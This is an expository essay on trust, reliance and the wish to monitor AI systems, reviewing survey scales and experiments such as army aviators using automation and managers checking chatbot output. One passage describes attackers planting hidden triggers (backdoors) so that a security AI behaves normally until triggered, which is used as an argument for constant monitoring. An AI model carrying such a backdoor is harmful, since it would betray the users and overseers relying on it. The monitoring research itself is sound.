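# Why people want to monitor AI systems they rely on

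## What trust, reliance and monitoring mean

People who hand a task to an automated system often want to watch the system do it. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task through many actions of its own) to sort six hundred receipts into tax categories. The agent renames the files and fills in a spreadsheet, which the owner will use to file a tax return. The owner watches a list of the agent's actions as it works, and afterwards checks how it categorized a dozen receipts. In a survey, the owner might agree with both "I rely on this system" and "I want to be able to check what it does". Psychologists, engineers and philosophers disagree about whether the second answer weakens the first. Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of trust, which some of them define so that watching a system is a sign of trusting it less.

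### Basic terms

Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system do a task or acting on its output. Some studies call this dependence. The shop owner is relying on the agent by the time the tax return goes out. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) adopts a more general definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in which relying on a person, an artefact or a natural process means acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. For example, someone who plans to sail at high tide relies on the tide. The supposition doesn't have to be a belief, and people can rely on things without noticing.

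Reliance intention is a person's stated willingness to rely on a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. It can differ from actual reliance. Lee and See observe in *Trust in automation* that operators may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in. For example, an employee may have to use a scheduling program because the firm has no other.

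Monitoring means gathering information about what a system is doing or has done, by watching it or by checking its output. The wish to monitor is a stated desire for a way to do this, whether or not the person would use it. An owner who insists on having the list of actions but never reads it wishes to monitor but doesn't do so. Oversight is monitoring together with the power to correct, stop or override the system. Reading the list while the agent works, with a stop button within reach, is oversight, but reading it the next morning, after the return has gone out, is only monitoring.

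Research on alarms uses "reliance" more narrowly, to mean not acting when the system is silent, and uses "compliance" to mean acting on an alert. If a machine has a warning light for overheating, an operator complies by stopping the machine when the light comes on, and relies on the light by letting the machine run while it is off, without reading the thermometer. Compliance and reliance can change separately. Frequent false alarms give the operator reason to ignore the light when it comes on, although it may be as likely as before to come on when the machine overheats. If the light sometimes fails to come on, the operator has reason to read the thermometer, even though every alert may still be genuine. Under this definition, reading the thermometer while the light is off already counts as relying on the light less, so some conflict between reliance and monitoring follows from the definition.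 In the broader sense, the operator still relies on the light between readings.

### Two definitions of trust

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, and it holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". That last condition had practical importance because American firms were moving to self-directed teams, in which managers could no longer observe employees directly and trust had to replace supervision.

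The clause concerns whether the willingness depends on monitoring. An owner who would hand over the receipts with or without the list of actions, and glances at it out of curiosity, meets the definition. Another owner, who would hand them over only if the list came with the agent, does not trust the agent in the 1995 sense, however good they think it is. A wish to monitor therefore counts against trust to the extent that reliance depends on monitoring, and an owner who says only that they want to monitor could be either kind.

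Mayer and colleagues also described a causal link between watching and distrust. They cite earlier work on supervisors in which low trust led to more surveillance. The employee may then take the surveillance as a sign of distrust and retaliate when the chance arises, and the supervisor, expecting this, keeps watching. The employee's part in this loop depends on being able to take offence, which is one reason for caution in applying the theory to software. Another reason, which they gave themselves, is that their definition of trust covers only a party whom the person sees as acting with a will of its own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but, in their terms, does not trust the weather. Later researchers have still applied the definition to machines. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate in a Dynamic Task Environment*, used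 it for an "AI" pilot that an experimenter played from a script. Their questionnaire, adapted from the 1995 work, included reverse-scored items (statements for which agreement lowers the total).

Two other distinctions from the 1995 model carry over more easily. The first is between being willing to take a risk and taking it. In the model, people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, so the same level of trust may be enough to let the agent handle receipts but not payroll. The second is between trust and cooperation. Someone can work smoothly with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, because little is then at stake. Similarly, an owner who lets the agent touch only copies of the files and has an accountant redo the return can work with the agent while hardly needing to trust it.

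In 2004 Lee and See offered engineers a definition of trust without the monitoring clause. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They placed this attitude in a sequence taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, reliance is the behaviour, and reliance intention comes between them. Lee and See quote the 1995 definition and class it among those that make trust an intention, because it refers to willingness. What the management researchers call trust therefore roughly corresponds to what the engineers call reliance intention. Lee and See wanted to keep the stages separate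 because workload, or operators' confidence in their own skill, can change what people do without changing their attitude to the machine.

Under the 2004 definition, the shop owner can trust the agent and still want to look at its work. Nothing in the attitude rules out checking. The definition also requires uncertainty and vulnerability, which give a person reason to check. Lee and See still link trust to watching, writing that trust replaces supervision where direct observation becomes impractical. But that is a claim about how people behave, which evidence could overturn, whereas the 1995 definition makes the link part of the meaning of trust.

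The engineers' definition also lets them ask whether trust is deserved. Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its abilities warrant, and distrust means trusting it less. As an example of overtrust, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. People who are tired or busy can be complacent about a system even if they judge its reliability fairly accurately.

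Researchers still use "trust" in different ways. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, found it treated as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, a form of confidence, and reliance itself. Raees and Papangelis report that work on AI-assisted decisions now generally uses "trust" for what users feel or perceive and "reliance" for what an observer can see them do, which is close to the 2004 scheme. Two studies that both report "trust" may still have measured different things, such as an attitude in one and reliance in the other.

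### Trust as reliance without supervision

Some philosophers make the absence of watching central to trust. Ferrario traces the idea that trust and monitoring are opposites back to Annette Baier and Partha Dasgupta in the 1980s. In 2010 Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, gave it a formula. The paper deals mainly with trust among the software agents of a distributed system, for example programs that buy and sell goods on a shared market. An agent that trusts saves effort twice, since another agent does the task and the first need not supervise. The more of its resources an agent spends on supervising, the less it trusts:

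y = (1 − 2x)³

Here x is the share of resources spent, from 0 to 1, and y is the level of trust. Trust is 1, its maximum, when no resources are spent. It falls to about 0.51 when a tenth are spent, zero when half are spent, and −1, or complete distrust, when all are spent. Other odd powers can replace the cube to allow for friendlier or more hostile surroundings. Taddeo chose the curve to express the idea, not to estimate how people behave.

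To illustrate human trust, Taddeo describes two customers whose banks pay their bills automatically. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen that the bank has paid every bill so far. The other picked a bank without researching it and would rather not think about bills. In Taddeo's account, both trust their banks because they delegate the task and don't supervise it. The careful customer fits this account awkwardly, because she knows the bank has paid her bills, so she or someone else must have checked.

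In *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019) define simple trust as a willingness to rely on someone or something for a goal, together with a plan to do so without gathering further information about its capabilities. Simple trust is compatible with past checking. A project manager may investigate a team of consultants thoroughly and trust them from the moment she stops. (The paper calls gathering information "control", but "monitoring" is the closer word because it involves no power to intervene.) Reflective trust is the belief that the other party is trustworthy, and full or "paradigmatic" trust requires both simple and reflective trust. Someone who holds the belief but checks anyway has only a "deviant" form of trust, like a worker who has good evidence of a colleague's merits but cannot overcome an old ethnic hatred.

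The shop owner seems quite different from that worker. Ferrario and colleagues define a trustworthy system as one whose properties give good reason to rely on it without control. An owner may think the agent sorts 98 of every 100 receipts correctly, but still look for the other two because tax errors are expensive. Because this owner thinks checks are necessary, the scheme puts them in the cell for no trust at all, along with someone who thinks the agent is useless. It has no place for people who think highly of a system but have a sensible reason to check it.

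Later versions soften the condition. Ferrario and Loi (2022) allow a little monitoring. Ferrario now holds that every case of reliance involves some degree of trust, depending on what the person invests in monitoring and what they expect to gain. This account handles the shop owner's case better, because the owner has somewhat less trust instead of none.

In *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi use the same distinction differently, to argue for monitoring. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as delegating it while keeping some control, above all the ability to end it. They argue that nobody should trust AI with security tasks. Trust requires predicting a system's behaviour from its past, but an attacker can plant a hidden trigger that leaves the system working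 normally until the trigger appears, so a clean record proves little. They would still delegate the work, but would constantly monitor the system against a second copy running under controlled conditions. Their argument is strongest where someone is trying to corrupt the system. A good record is better evidence for a receipt sorter that nobody is trying to attack. Their position shows how a person can reject trust, in the philosophers' sense, while endorsing both reliance and monitoring.

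Under Goldberg's definition, someone can check a system and still rely on it. A sailor, for example, can act on the supposition that the tide will turn at half past eight and still look at the water. Likewise, the shop owner who opens a dozen of the six hundred receipts still relies on the agent for the other 588. Sorting all six hundred again by hand and filing from that list would end that reliance, because the owner would no longer be using the agent's output.

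### Relying and monitoring as separate choices

Relying and monitoring are both things people do, and a person can do either without the other. The table sorts only behaviour, not what people say about their reliance or about wanting to check.

| | Monitoring | Not monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Relying** | A shop owner files a tax return from an AI agent's spreadsheet after checking a dozen of the receipts. | A customer leaves the bank to pay the bills and never opens a statement. |
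| **Not relying** | A driver follows a route from memory and keeps the navigation app running to see what it would have suggested. | A mill worker switches off an automated controller, runs the machine by hand and ignores the controller's readings. |

People can move between cells without changing their opinion of the system. If the shop owner finds no mistakes for three years and stops opening receipts, the owner has gone from relying on the system and monitoring it to relying on it without monitoring. The owner may still sincerely say in a survey that being able to check matters.

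## How people report reliance and the wish to monitor

Researchers usually use questionnaires to find out whether people would rely on a system or would like to monitor it. Respondents mark how much they agree with each statement in a list. On one scale for robots and other automation, a wish to monitor a system lowers a person's score for willingness to rely on it. This scoring rule comes from research on employees and their bosses.

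### From supervisors to robots

In 1999 Roger Mayer and James Davis turned the management definition of trust into four statements for employees to rate. Two are about power. One covers whether employees would let top management have complete control over their future in the company, and the other whether they would prefer to keep management from influencing issues that matter to them. The remaining two are about monitoring. One covers whether employees would be comfortable giving management a critical task even if they couldn't monitor what happened to it. The other, in a version about supervisors, reads "I really wish I had a good way to keep an eye on" the supervisor. It is reverse-scored, so employees who agree with it get a lower trust score.

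The statement about a critical task fits the 1995 definition closely, because it describes a willingness to rely that doesn't depend on monitoring. The statement about wanting to keep an eye on someone fits less well. The shop owner who would hand over the receipts even without a list of the agent's actions would still score lower for wanting one. In Mayer and Davis's own data, people's answers to the four statements weren't very consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was only about 0.6, and researchers often look for at least 0.7.

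Later researchers rewrote the statements for machines. *Trusting Robocop*, a study of an autonomous security robot, describes a scale made up of the four Mayer statements, with the robot in place of the person, and six new ones. An example is "I would rely on the robot without hesitation." Other studies credit this ten-item reliance intentions scale to Joseph Lyons and Svyatoslav Guznov, who used it in a 2019 paper on trust in machines. The monitoring statement changed only slightly. *No Evidence for an Effect of the Smell of Hexanal on Trust* (Croijmans, van Erp and colleagues, 2022) gives it as "I really wish I had a good way to monitor" the robot's decisions.

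The new wording has a different connotation. Employees who want to keep an eye on a supervisor probably suspect them of something, while someone who wants to monitor a robot's decisions may only think that robots make mistakes. The score counts both wishes as a lack of trust.

The experiment by Croijmans and colleagues gives an idea of the circumstances in which people answer this item. Ninety participants looked at eight coloured shapes for three quarters of a second and said whether a particular shape had appeared in a particular place. They then saw the answer of Vector, a palm-sized toy robot, and could change their own. Vector was right two thirds of the time, but the participants didn't know this and got no feedback on anyone's answers. They filled in a Dutch translation of the scale after each of four rounds, which differed in what they could smell. (The smell of cut grass, which had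 seemed to increase trust between people, had no significant effect on trust in the robot.)

The researchers chose this scale because it had done best in an earlier comparison of four trust questionnaires. People in that comparison could mark items as not applicable to robots, and nobody marked any of this scale's items as inapplicable to robots in general. People therefore seem to find it meaningful to wish for a way to monitor a robot, although we can't tell from this what they mean by it.

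A questionnaire may not measure monitoring even when its developers include monitoring in their definition of trust. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) is an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots. The developers of the scale it covers define trust in automation much as the 1995 definition does, with a similar clause about monitoring, but the catalogue's reviewers judged that the final items don't capture trust as the developers had defined it.

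### What an average score hides

Most of these scales run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). To reverse an item, the researcher subtracts the answer from 8, so a 6 becomes a 2. Suppose two people answer three statements about relying on a system and one about wishing to monitor it:

| | Three reliance items | Wish to monitor | Wish after reversal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
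| **Person A** | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 2 | 5.0 |
| **Person B** | 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 5 | 5.0 |

Person A is more willing than Person B to rely on the system and much keener to monitor it. Person B is mildly willing to rely on it and has little interest in monitoring it. Their averages are identical, so a researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that they have the same attitude to the system. If Person A had given the same reliance answers but answered 2 on monitoring, indicating no interest in it, Person A's average would have been 6.0.

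In the ten-item version, each item counts for less, so the distortion is smaller than with four items. Someone who scores 6 on the other nine items will average 6.1 if they strongly disagree with the monitoring statement and 5.5 if they strongly agree. But the total contains almost no information about the wish to monitor, so a researcher who wanted to study it would have to go back to the individual answers.

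Cronbach's alpha can't show whether the monitoring item belongs with the others. Croijmans and colleagues found an alpha of 0.92 for the ten items, against 0.83 in the original study, and *Trusting Robocop* reports 0.96. These values are high, but alpha depends on the average correlation across all pairs of items, and a ten-item scale has 45 pairs. Suppose the monitoring item has no correlation with the other nine, while those nine correlate with each other at 0.67. The average correlation over the 45 pairs is then about 0.54, which gives an alpha of 0.92. A scale can therefore reach the alpha found in the robot experiment even if its monitoring item measures something different from the other nine. Ruling this out requires the correlation between the monitoring item and the rest of the scale.

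Some researchers shorten the scale, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat et al. (2023) used six of the ten items, which they describe as the ones relevant to their task. They don't list the six in their description of the measures, and their results include one average for all six but no item means or loadings, so it is unclear whether they kept the monitoring item.

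In one study, students searched 40 sites in a simulated town, and at each site a computer recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot protected the student's character but took time. One version of the computer used a fixed balance between safety and speed, and another adapted its advice as it learned each student's preferences. In the first experiment, with 30 students, both versions started from a good estimate of what students generally wanted. The students followed the advice of both versions about equally often (36 times out of 40) and reported similar trust in them, but, puzzlingly, their reliance intentions were lower for the adaptive version, at 3.70 against 4.34.

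Bhat et al. suggest that the students may have found the adaptive version less predictable. If so, they may have wanted to monitor it more, which would have lowered the score if the questionnaire included the monitoring item. That item could hardly explain the whole gap, because the wish to monitor would have to rise by nearly four points on a seven-point scale to lower a six-item average by 0.64 on its own. It could explain part of the gap, but the published averages don't show whether it did.

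### Wording or a separate attitude

The monitoring item might fit poorly with the rest of the scale because it measures a separate attitude, so that people's willingness to rely on a system is only weakly related to their interest in watching it. The reverse wording may also contribute. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others skim and miss that a statement is reversed. Both habits weaken the correlation between reversed items and the rest, whatever the items are about.

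The Jian scale shows how hard it can be to separate these explanations. Published by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues in 2000, it is the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation. Five of its twelve items express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is deceptive". The other seven mostly express trust, such as "The system is dependable". No item mentions monitoring, and the one about being wary probably comes closest. Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so they told users of the scale to reverse the scores on the five distrust items and add up all twelve. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database are quite critical of how the scale was built. People in the original research had rated single words, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements.

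Factor analysis tests whether a scale measures one thing. It identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, called factors, and gives each item a loading that shows how closely it is tied to each factor. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) applied it to 503 completed Jian questionnaires from six US Army experiments in which people and an autonomous agent looked for targets in a simulated environment. The items split into two factors, with loadings of 0.71 to 0.87 for the five distrust items on one and 0.62 to 0.93 for the seven trust items on the other.

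After reversal, the two factors correlated at 0.56, or at 0.69 when the researchers kept only the first questionnaire from each of 91 participants. People who trust the agent more therefore tend to distrust it less, but trust and distrust share only about a third to a half of their variation. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers should score the two separately.

The distrust items are also the reversed items, and they come first in the questionnaire. The two factors could therefore reflect a real difference between trust and distrust, or how people respond to negative statements, or how they respond to the first few questions on a page. Factor analysis of this scale can't distinguish between these explanations.

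In an experiment with 20 participants, Wright and colleagues found that the trust items correlated in all four conditions with how reliable people thought the agent was, while the distrust items did so in only one. They take this as a sign that distrust is a distinct attitude. But with 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the distrust correlations in the other three conditions may have been too small to detect. Careless answers to negative statements would also weaken those correlations.

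The researchers' data cleaning may have excluded some of the participants most relevant to understanding people who rely on a system and still want to watch it. They deleted a questionnaire as contradictory if at least three of the five distrust answers were the same as at least four of the seven trust answers. This rule could exclude someone who gave a 5 to being wary and suspicious of the agent, and also a 5 to being confident in it and finding it dependable. Some of these respondents had surely stopped reading, but others may have held a mixed opinion. Deleting them makes trust and distrust look more like opposites than they are, so the rule can't have created the two factors. Together with the other checks for careless answers and the removal of incomplete forms, it eliminated 101 of 604 questionnaires.

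Being wary seems to differ somewhat from other kinds of distrust. In the army data, it correlated with the trust items at only 0.25 to 0.38 after reversal, compared with 0.39 to 0.54 for the expectation that the system would cause harm. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave the Jian scale to 270 Americans who had read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app. They also found two factors, but the item on being wary, which had clearly belonged with distrust in the army data, loaded similarly on both (0.40 on distrust and 0.48 on trust). Someone who doesn't suspect a medical app of deceiving anyone can still be wary of it because a wrong diagnosis would be serious, and could wish to monitor it for the same reason.

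Better evidence comes from a scale that Stephanie Merritt and colleagues published in 2019 to measure a person's tendency towards complacency. They wrote ten statements about automation in general, which 475 paid online workers rated from 1 to 5. Five statements are about using automation to reduce workload, for example by giving it a task when busy, and five are about monitoring, for example whether constant monitoring is a waste of time. The statements again formed two factors, but the correlation between the factors was only 0.12 in one half of the sample and 0.21 in the other, where the estimate allowed for measurement error. That is much weaker than the correlation between trust and distrust in the Jian scale.

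Two of the statements bear closely on whether people can want both to rely on automation and to monitor it. The workers gave an average of 4.0 out of 5 both to the statement that it makes sense to delegate to automation when they have a lot to do and to the statement that they should pay attention to an automated aid's performance even if it can help them. The correlation between the two was 0.01 (after reversal of the statement about paying attention), so how keen someone was to delegate didn't predict whether they thought they should pay attention. Answers to both statements varied by about the same amount, so the lack of correlation doesn't come from everyone giving the same answer to one of them.

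Reverse wording can't easily explain this. Two of the five monitoring statements favour monitoring and three oppose it, yet all five loaded on the same factor (0.49 to 0.67). For instance, people who said they would watch automation carefully for errors even when busy tended to reject the statement that automation doesn't usually need much attention (a correlation of 0.49 after reversal). If people had grouped the statements only by direction, the two favourable ones would have separated from the other three.

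Wording had some effect on the answers. The statement that people should pay attention correlated at 0.41 with the other statement in favour of monitoring, but at only 0.22 to 0.28 with the three against it. The same survey included another questionnaire, about whether people expect automation to be perfect, and its reverse-worded items worked so badly that the researchers dropped them, as they had in earlier research.

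Among people who answered the complacency scale, a general tendency to trust machines correlated at 0.56 with wanting automation to reduce workload, but at only 0.16 with the view that monitoring is unnecessary. So people who trust machines are much more willing to hand work over to them, but only slightly less inclined to think that someone should watch. The main limitation is that Merritt and colleagues asked about automation in general, under heavy workload. Someone who thinks automation generally deserves attention may feel no need to watch a particular system they have used for years.

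### What people mean by "wish"

The word "wish" is also a problem, because wishing for a good way to monitor a robot usually implies not having one. The shop owner who already has a complete list of the agent's actions might disagree with the statement because the list is good enough. This owner would then score as more willing to rely on the agent than an owner who wants a list but has none, even if they think equally well of the agent. Someone who doesn't care whether the receipts end up in the right categories might also disagree.

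In the experiment with Vector, participants had no way to tell when the robot was right, so those who agreed with the item about wishing for a way to monitor it may have just been describing their situation. An experimenter could test this by giving half the participants a record of the robot's past answers. If those participants wished less for a way to monitor the robot but were no more willing to rely on it, the item would be measuring the lack of a tool. It would also help to ask people separately whether they have a good way to monitor the system and whether they want one.

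Wishing to monitor also takes no effort. Merritt and colleagues mentioned being busy in their statements because they expected that almost everyone would otherwise claim to monitor frequently. Even so, people agreed less when a statement implied more effort. The average was 4.0 for the view that people should pay attention to an automated aid, but about 3.3 for being likely to watch it carefully when there is a lot to do. The complacency scale can therefore show a gap between thinking that monitoring is right and expecting to do it, which a single item about wishing for a way to monitor can't.

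A separate attitude is the best-supported explanation for a poor fit, because one appeared in the complacency scale with statements worded in both directions. Reverse wording probably adds noise too. The ambiguity of "wish" is a particular problem for the reliance intentions scale, and could make the item fit badly even if the other two explanations were wrong.

### Asking about reliance and checking separately

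Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people what they would do with and without a check. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, did this with 134 managers and other decision-makers in manufacturing and related industries. They did three tasks with data from a simulated factory, using either a dashboard of charts or a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to act on the information alone, after a colleague's second opinion, and after checking it with another analytical tool.

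The managers were about equally willing to act on the chatbot's information alone and on the dashboard's, and there was still no clear difference when they also had a colleague's opinion. But once they had verified the information with another tool, they were more willing to act on the chatbot's than on the dashboard's (p = 0.009). Figliè and colleagues would have missed this difference if they had asked only about acting on the information alone. The finding was exploratory, since their main test was the question about relying on the information alone. They compared the two interfaces on each question, so the results also don't show how much a check increased anyone's willingness to rely on the information.

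Questions like these could separate the two kinds of shop owner who want a list of the agent's actions, since both would agree with the item about wishing to monitor. Owners who would hand over the receipts even without the list would give a high rating to acting on the agent's work, with or without a check. Owners who would hand over the receipts only with the list would give a low rating to acting on the agent's work alone and a high rating to acting after verification.

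A person can be willing to rely on something after verifying it but not want to verify it. They might find checking tedious and choose another tool. So these questions measure whether reliance depends on a check, and a researcher who wants to know whether people want to check has to ask that too.

Another approach is to ask people how they behave when they work with AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about using generative AI, describes a scale by Hou and colleagues for people solving problems with such systems. Hou and colleagues analysed 800 responses and found four patterns of use, which they called reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative. They confirmed the result with two further sets of 730 and 1,173 responses. Cautious and collaborative use are scored separately, so a person can score high on both. High scores on both would be a natural way to describe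 Person A, who relies on the system a good deal and wants to monitor it. Adding the four scores together would hide this combination.

*Beyond AI Literacy* argues that researchers should distinguish between reliance, trust and dependency. Dependency here means something closer to addiction, and the scale for it covers preoccupation with generative AI, harm from using it and feeling bad without it. A shop owner who uses an AI agent for the tax return every year relies on it heavily in the ordinary sense, but would probably score close to zero on this scale.

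### Surveys of the general public

Large surveys usually ask about AI in general rather than a particular system. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought that AI needed regulation.

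These figures show that many people both use AI and want it regulated. If 66% of respondents use AI regularly and 70% want regulation, at least 36% must do both, because the two figures add up to 136%. The overlap could be as large as 66%, if every regular user wanted regulation. The totals don't show whether regular users are more or less likely than other people to want it. Regular use is also a weak sign of reliance, since it includes people who ask a chatbot for dinner ideas but don't use its suggestions.

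Wanting regulation is different from wanting to monitor a system oneself, and people can want regulation so that they don't have to monitor it. Most bank customers want someone to inspect banks, partly because they don't want to read a bank's financial statements before opening an account. Similarly, someone might support strict rules for medical AI so that they can follow its advice without looking into how it works. A person who answers yes to regulation and no to the item about monitoring a robot's decisions may be consistent.

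The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a survey of about 5,000 US adults that June. Around six in ten said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and nearly three quarters were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday activities. Since both groups are majorities, some people must belong to both. Knowing too little about AI probably doesn't explain the wish for more control, because in an earlier Pew survey, from 2024, just over half of the public and a similar share of AI experts wanted more control over AI in their own lives.

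Control over AI in one's own life could still mean several things. A job applicant may want to stop an employer's software from screening their application, another person may want to switch off the AI summaries in a search engine, and a third may want to see why a bank's system turned down their loan. Only the third clearly wants to monitor the system. The answers are also weak evidence about reliance on systems that people chose for themselves, because many of the systems that affect them belong to someone else.

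In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, about two thirds of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. This figure combines people who skipped the check once with people who never check, and some of them may have used AI for tasks in which a mistake hardly mattered. Still, it is nearly as large as the share of all respondents who thought AI needed regulation.

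## Whether trust predicts use and watching

Lee and See describe a sequence in which trust leads to an intention to rely on a system, and the intention leads to reliance. People who trust a system more should therefore use it more, and many researchers also expect them to watch it less. To test this, researchers ask people how much they trust a system and record what they do with it. Reported trust is a poor predictor of who will use a system most. It may be a slightly better predictor of who will watch it, but that evidence comes from fewer and smaller studies, some of which found the opposite.

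### Trust and use

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and reliance on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more don't necessarily use it more. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) drew on 14 articles to collect 25 correlations between people's stated trust and how much they used the automation or followed its advice. The average was 0.15.

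That is a small correlation. Its square, about 2%, is the share of the variation in use that goes with variation in trust. In about 55% of randomly chosen pairs of people, the person who trusted the system more would also use it more (assuming that both measures follow a bell curve), compared with 50% if trust and use were unrelated.

The 25 individual results range from −0.23 to 0.71, and eight are negative. Some of this variation is chance, since the highest value comes from an experiment with six people. But results also differ within large samples. For one sample of 360 people, Patton lists a correlation of 0.30 for a system with a lower degree of automation and 0.09 for one with a higher degree.

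Imprecise measurement also lowers correlations, but it probably isn't the main reason the average is so low. Suppose the trust questionnaires have a consistency of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the records of use have a consistency of 0.5. Correcting for both would raise the average correlation from 0.15 to only about 0.22.

A better explanation is that people compare the system with themselves. In Patton's first experiment, people ran a simulated warehouse and could choose to use an automated aid. They used it more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in their own ability. Two shop owners might trust the AI agent equally, but the one who used to be a bookkeeper may still prefer to sort the receipts by hand. In a 1995 study by Victor Riley, which Patton describes, people's confidence in their own skill also influenced whether they used automation, but it didn't accurately reflect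 how good they were at the task.

Trust and use are more closely linked when the system itself changes. Patton and Wickens separately analyzed experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. For example, if an upgrade to the shop owners' agent raised their average trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the share of receipts they gave it might rise by only 10 points. A firm that used a survey of its customers' trust to estimate the change in use would get the direction right but overestimate the size.

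This is compatible with the low correlation across people. When everyone uses the same system, their trust differs mostly because the people themselves differ, and some rate almost anything highly. When the system improves, nearly everyone has a reason to trust and use it more. Trust can therefore help explain why an upgrade changes how much people use a system, even though it is a poor predictor of who will use it most.

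### Army aviators

Professional operators might match their use of automation to their trust more closely than students do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four computer-simulation trials of about five minutes each, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor a system at the same time.

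Automation was available for every task, with 70% reliability in two trials and 90% in the other two. Aviators could switch it on whenever they liked, and saw a prompt suggesting it when their performance on a task fell below a threshold. Before the trials, they filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in the Jian scale.

Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators kept the automation on (p > 0.48), whether they switched it on without a prompt, or whether they followed a prompt. Aviators who scored higher on the questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation also scored higher on the one about their trust in this system. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable.

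The type of task made a large difference to how often the aviators handed it over without being prompted. Each of the 17 aviators had four trials, which gave 68 opportunities per task. They handed over managing resources 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and monitoring the system 24 times. Ranes and colleagues point out that managing resources and tracking need continuous attention, which makes them natural tasks to hand over. Workload mattered too, though mainly for whether the aviators followed prompts. Their average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't.

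Ranes and colleagues see a gap between belief and behaviour, but 17 people are too few to establish one. With that many, a correlation between trust and use has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.15, as in Patton's review, a simple comparison of 17 people would detect it only about one time in eleven. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 350 people. The study therefore can't distinguish no relation from a weak one, or even rule out a moderate one. Repeated trials help show the effects of task and workload, which varied for each aviator, but they don't increase the number of people in the sample.

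The trust measure may also have hidden something, because the analysis used the total score on the Jian scale, which combines trust and distrust.

Aviators who switched the automation on themselves kept it on for a larger share of the trial than those who switched it on after a prompt. Ranes and colleagues attribute this to having a choice. But the prompt appeared only after performance had dropped, so prompted aviators probably switched the automation on later, when less of the trial was left.

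The more the aviators used the automation, the better they performed, but they didn't report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it was working well, which would mean they relied on it and watched it at the same time. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers recorded the aviators' eye movements but didn't include them in this analysis.

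### How researchers measure watching

An eye tracker uses a camera to follow a person's pupils and estimate where they are looking. The researcher marks out areas of interest, such as the panel that shows what the automation is doing, and counts how often the person's gaze rests there (each pause is called a fixation) or adds up how long it stays. Researchers often call these looks visual sampling, because the person sees only moments of a constantly changing display. Without an eye tracker, an experimenter can hide information behind a button and count how often people press it. This is closer to the shop owner's situation, since the owner has to open a receipt to check it.

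Looks and clicks are useful measures because they don't depend on what people say about themselves, and researchers can record them without interrupting the task. But a person who looks at an automated display isn't always checking it. They may be looking at it to follow its advice, which is a way of using the system, or staring at it while thinking about something else.

People also look more often at things that change quickly, however much they trust them. TU Delft's *Cyber Ergonomics Sampling Behavior*, a set of lecture slides, summarizes work by John Senders, who found that the nature of a signal drives monitoring more than the way it is displayed. The slides give a formula for this:

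f = 1.34 f<sub>b</sub> + 0.17

Here f is how often people look at an instrument and f<sub>b</sub> is the signal's bandwidth, roughly how fast it changes. Trust doesn't appear in the formula. The slides also cite Neville Moray's finding that practice makes people more sensitive to patterns in a signal, so an experienced operator may look at different times from a beginner who trusts the system just as much.

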